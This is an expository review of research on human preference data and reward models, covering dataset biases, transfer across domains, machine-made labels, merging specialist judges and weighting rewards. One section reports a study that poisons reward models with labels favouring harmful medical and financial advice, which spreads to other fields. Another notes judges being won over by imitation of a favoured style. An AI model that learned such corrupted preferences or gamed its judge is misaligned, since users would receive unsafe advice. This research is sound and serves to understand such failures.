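A developer who knows the direction of a bias can sometimes correct it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding what a preference dataset rewards without guessing in advance. The method converts both answers in a pair into numerical representations of their meaning and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network then describes the difference using about four of 32 features. GPT-5 reads examples of each feature and names it, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length is held constant.

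They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers. Annotators in all of them favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
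| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

The Arena and HH-RLHF labels favour opposite responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the labels preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals of toxic requests. HH-RLHF's labels are safer in this respect, but they penalise admitting uncertainty, which could teach a model to sound confident when it should not.

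The sustainability result arose instead because the topic was irrelevant to many of the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a label records only which answer the annotator preferred, not why, so a reward model could learn that sustainability itself is bad and apply this to a question about reducing energy use.

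This ambiguity affects any preference pair whose answers differ in several ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (*From Weights to Words*, 2026) tried to resolve it by asking people about the reasons for their choices. They ran two experiments, one with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Their system showed participants what it had inferred from each choice, for example that they valued privacy, and let them correct it. The corrections improved predictions of the participants' later choices. Collecting more choices without corrections would reduce random error, but it could not separate the effects of two features that always occur together.

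Movva and colleagues corrected the Arena data by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss on mathematics, instruction-following or other skills. Adding more Arena votes would not have produced this improvement, because the voters agreed with each other.

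## Experiments on transfer to other domains and on mixing signals

Preference datasets differ in the qualities their labels favor, which is a problem for a developer who has to use one collected for another purpose. A hospital that can't afford to have physicians compare thousands of summaries might instead train on preferences about everyday chat or Reddit posts, or collect a few medical labels and combine them with general ones. Experiments on reusing preferences mainly test the effect of matching the domain, and hardly any measure what an answer led to.

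### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models transfer between six public preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. The table shows how often a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B picked the preferred answer in each helpfulness dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpful) | Tested on UltraFeedback |
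|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Across all six datasets and two model families, reward models trained on a different dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than those trained on the target dataset's own labels. The average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. All three helpfulness datasets contain general preference data, so reward models transfer imperfectly even from one set of general preferences to another. The datasets differ in prompts, writing style and judges, so the drops can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

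Training a model on labels from the dataset it is tested on does not always give the highest accuracy. On the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama model trained on that dataset's own labels was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 96.5% for a model trained on RAIL, a dataset less than a third of the size.

Training with task rewards can also transfer to other domains. *RecoAtlas* (2026) trains shopping agents with reinforcement learning to find the right set of products. On musical instruments, an untrained model succeeded on 6.1% of queries, models trained on clothing on 7.0–7.3%, and models trained on instruments on 9.0–10.4%. On clothing, training on instruments raised success as much as training on clothing with the better of two rewards, but only from 1.1% to about 1.95%, or from roughly 22 to 38 of 1,960 queries.

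### From Reddit posts to news articles

Reward-model accuracy only indirectly predicts what a language model will write. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained the language models themselves. They assumed that a developer has human preference data in a source domain but only unlabelled examples in the target domain.

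The main test used 92,000 preference pairs on summaries of Reddit posts as the source and news articles with human-written highlights as the target. Another used questions from a Reddit forum for engineers as the source and questions from one for cooks as the target. The study compared five training objectives on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B: DPO, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, PPO, ORPO and GRPO. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary imitation and needs no reference model, while GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt.

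GPT-5-nano then compared each output with a human-written reference. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the model's text. These are some of the results for Llama on summaries:

| Fine-tuning data | Preference training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Reddit | None | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Reddit | DPO, Reddit pairs | 89.9% | 58.1% |
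| Reddit | GRPO, Reddit pairs | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Reddit and news | DPO, Reddit pairs | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| Machine-made news summaries | DPO, machine-made news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| Machine-made news summaries | GRPO, machine-made news pairs | 87.2% | 80.2% |

After training on Reddit data, the gap between win rates on Reddit and news was 32 points for DPO and only 4 for GRPO, from which Karouzos and colleagues conclude that GRPO avoids overspecialising. This overstates GRPO's advantage. The two models did almost equally well on news, and GRPO's gap is small because it gained little on Reddit. The untrained model already had a gap of 29 points, so news highlights may be harder to beat.

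OLMo gives clearer evidence of specialisation, because its win rates in the two domains started less than 3 points apart. After fine-tuning on both domains and DPO on the Reddit pairs, its win rate was 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news, up from 39.1% on news. In both models, preferences from one domain also helped in the other, but less than in their own.

Plain text from the target domain recovered some of the difference. Adding the news articles and their highlights to Llama's fine-tuning data, with no preference labels on news, raised its win rate on news after DPO from 58.1% to 68.5%.

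### What machine-made labels add

For the last two rows of the table, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote three summaries of each news article. Each summary was the chosen answer in a preference pair, and the human highlights were the rejected answer. When trained on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B did far better on news, and a random tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it.

The improvement could have come from the larger model's skill rather than from the domain. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues had the same model write summaries of the Reddit posts and trained on those instead. With DPO, this raised the win rate on news from 58.1% to 62.9%, compared with 78.5% for machine-made news pairs. So 4.8 points of the 20.4-point gain came from the change of labels and 15.6 from the change of domain. This is a clean test of domain match because the same model produced both sets of labels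 by the same procedure.

The size of the gain is less certain. Every machine-made pair trains the model to favour Llama-3.3-70B's style over the human highlights, and in the test another language model judges whether the output is better than highlights of the same kind. GPT-5-nano had preferred Llama-3.3-70B's summaries to the human ones in 96.5% of the pairs it checked, so a model that imitated them was almost certain to score well. The researchers compared the judge with human annotators only for question answering, not for summaries.

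Machine-made labels also made the output much more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, where 0 means all 16 have the same meaning. The score was 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit, 0.24 after adding DPO and 0.07 after DPO on machine-made news pairs. The last model's summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football technology all began with "The article discusses". That template appeared in about 10% of its summaries, a similar share of the larger model's and only 0.2% of the human ones.

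Some uniformity may be acceptable in news summaries. On this task, GRPO with machine-made labels kept a diversity score of 0.25 and won 80.2% of comparisons, better than DPO on both measures.

For question answering, the move from engineering to cooking seemed to do almost no harm, as win rates in the two forums differed by only a few points under most methods. But one model trained on engineers' preferences explained the vegetables under a roasting turkey largely as a way to stop the fat from smoking and catching fire. When the judge's instructions also penalised answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, the win rate of the model trained with DPO on engineers' preferences fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the model trained on machine-made cooking pairs rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. A general judge can therefore miss some of the harm done by training on another domain's preferences, much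 as ordinary ratings missed differences in comprehension.

Safety transferred poorly between topics. After fine-tuning on answers to requests about cybercrime, only about 40% of answers to requests about violence were safe. Machine-generated examples about violence raised this share above 95% on Llama with every method except PPO.

### Adding a domain to a general reward model

A developer with a few domain labels can start from a reward model already trained on general preferences. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this approach, tested how to add a domain's preferences to such a model without erasing the general ones.

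Their domain preferences were machine-generated, with no judgements from people who work in those domains. They had ChatGPT answer each of 13,000 everyday instructions four times, as a researcher, a business manager, a talk-show host and a poet. In the business set, for example, the manager's answer counted as better than the others. This produced 52,000 pairs for the four domains.

The researchers trained a pretrained language model as a reward model on general preference data such as HH-RLHF, then on preferences from one of the four domains. With LLaMA-7B, including the general stage raised average accuracy on domain pairs from 77.9% to 83.1%.

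The domain stage eroded accuracy on general preferences, and two changes reduced the damage. One was to use more varied data in the general stage, which lowered domain accuracy slightly, to 82.2%. The other was to keep the model practising ordinary text prediction on the chosen answers during the domain stage:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the model kept much more of its general accuracy, and its domain accuracy barely changed (82.9%). With $\mu = 1$, its accuracy on the domain pairs dropped noticeably. These results may not carry over to real experts' preferences, because telling a poet's voice from a manager's is much easier than telling sound medical advice from subtly bad advice.

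### Merging specialist judges

Later work tries to combine several specialists in one reward model. *DogeRM*, an early example, takes a weighted average of the parameters of a general reward model and language models specialised in mathematics or code (*DogeRM* (2024) tests several weights). The obvious alternative is to train one model on all the domains together, but they can interfere with each other. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, explain why. If training minimises a weighted sum of losses, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the loss in domain $e$ by about

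$$-\eta\Big[\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d\neq e}\lambda_d \langle g_e, g_d\rangle\Big]$$

Here $\lambda_d$ is the weight on domain $d$ and $g_d$ is the gradient of its loss. The first term is the progress in a domain that comes from its own data. The second is negative when data from other domains moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction. If mathematics data contributes 1 unit of progress in mathematics and safety data contributes −0.4, the model improves at mathematics 60% as fast as it would without the safety data. If safety data contributes −1.2 instead, the model gets worse at mathematics.

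Su and colleagues measured this with a 7-billion-parameter judge model that writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. They added training domains one at a time.

| Training domains | Safety accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

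Adding the other domains to training lowered accuracy in mathematics by almost 4 points, a modest loss that left it well above its starting level. Training on mathematics also improved the judge's performance on code.

Su and colleagues train a separate specialist for each domain and then teach a single student model from all of them. The student writes a judgement, and the specialist for that domain gives a probability for each token in it. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. On eight benchmarks, this improved the average score by 4.6% to 5.6% in relative terms over training on all the data together. The gain comes from how the domains are combined, so it does not show that any particular kind of label is better.

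### How far narrow labels spread

Narrow preference data can also change a model's behaviour in domains it doesn't cover. In the simulated shop, training on immediate ratings of product advice made a model worse at spotting invented facts elsewhere. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested a more extreme case by training reward models on deliberately bad labels.

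They used 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and labelled the harmful answer as better. One pair concerned a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure during a fever. The sound answer advised the parent to have a doctor see her that day, while the harmful one said there was usually no need to rush to hospital.

The two Skywork reward models had been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Before the extra training, the Llama version never scored the harmful answer higher in 799 test pairs covering eight fields. After training on medical pairs, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from the seven other fields, including law, home repairs and computer security. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97%. A different language model had written the test pairs, so the reward model hadn't merely learned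 one generator's style.

A standard benchmark would have shown only a weak sign of the problem. The Llama version's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8% to about 79%, still above the unmodified Qwen version's. On open-ended questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world, the harmful preference was much weaker, at 17% after medical training and 37% after financial training.

The same pairs had less effect on the underlying language models than on the reward models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a higher probability to the harmful answer in 25% of pairs before training and in 67–71% after DPO. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose only from 23% to about 30%. The comparison is inexact because a reward model's score and a language model's probabilities are different measures. In free-form answers to the open-ended questions, DPO produced no misaligned answers. Puri and Prakash did not train a language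 model on the corrupted reward models, so it is unknown how much of the harm would pass into its answers.

The labels were deliberately wrong, so the experiment shows how far the effects of labels can spread, not that medical or financial data is harmful. A control run used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The resulting model still rated sound advice above harmful advice in about 90% of the test pairs, but the average margin shrank from 37 points to 3. The politer answers also tended to be less specific, which may explain why the model sometimes rated reassuring but harmful advice higher.

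The smaller margin could matter in RLHF even when the ranking is right. The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't shrink with the margin, so unless the developer adjusts it, training would provide a much weaker incentive to avoid harmful advice.

### Weighted rewards

The simplest way to combine general and domain signals is to give every answer several scores and add the scores with fixed weights. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions and the tutor trained on predicted student answers both used this method. In both, putting more weight on one signal generally lowered scores on the other.

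The weights mean little unless the scores have similar scales. If a developer gave equal weight to the original Skywork model and the version trained on politeness, the original would contribute 37 points to the average difference between answers on the test pairs and the politeness version only 3. The politeness version would therefore have about 7% of the influence rather than half. Rescaling the scores before adding them would fix this.

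### Separate prompts for each reward

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes a setup in which each domain has its own prompts and reward function. This avoids applying a medical reward to a request to write a poem, where it would make no sense. The mix of prompts controls the balance between domains.

*StatLLaMA* (2026) describes a language model specialised in statistics. Its developers tried reinforcement learning on different ratios of statistics questions to school mathematics problems, and the results depended heavily on the ratio. Modest gains in statistics often came with losses in general ability, whereas DPO balanced the two better.

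Domains with equal numbers of prompts can still have unequal influence on training. If judgements on mathematics average 900 tokens and those on safety 300, mathematics supplies 75% of the tokens and therefore most of the training signal. Su and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each domain's signal by its intended share divided by its actual share. To give the two domains equal weight, the multipliers would be 0.67 for mathematics and 2 for safety.

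*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a production model built for a company's internal requests. Its developers mixed instruction-following prompts with prompts for calling software functions, each with its own automatic check. In preliminary experiments, this joint training consistently made the model worse at following strict instructions. Long training on one domain instead lowered scores on general benchmarks. The developers therefore trained three specialist models from the same starting point and merged their parameters.

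In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) merged models fine-tuned on legal data with the originals in different proportions. When the original model had more weight, the merged model kept more general ability but improved less in law. Every merging method they tried had this trade-off.

### General preferences first, domain second

Cheng and colleagues' results support learning general preferences before domain-specific ones, at least for reward models. *Thomson* (2026) describes a language model trained in the same order, first with DPO on a broad mixture of preferences, then with DPO on multi-step research tasks.

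The order of domains can matter a great deal in supervised fine-tuning, and the best order varies. When Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on news and then on Reddit posts, it won 56.4% of comparisons on news. In the opposite order, it won only 35.2%, even though it finished on the target domain. Fine-tuning on news alone reached 54.9%, so adding Reddit posts first somehow made the model worse at news. This is a single comparison, and Reddit posts are not general preference data, but the result is a good reason for developers to test both orders.

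Many developers also keep general data in the domain stage to prevent forgetting. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) teaches a model new facts through preference pairs, and half of its training data is general preferences. Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed during that stage, but the experiment doesn't isolate how much the general data contributed to this stability.

Thede and colleagues tested the effect of including general data in legal training. Removing it made some abilities worse and others better, so keeping it had no consistent benefit. Training on general data alone caused about as much forgetting as training on the legal mixture. The training method mattered far more. With matched data, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores across a wide range of abilities by an average of 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for DPO. In their main legal runs, DPO also produced a larger average gain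 on a legal benchmark than supervised fine-tuning, so its smaller losses were not a result of learning less law.
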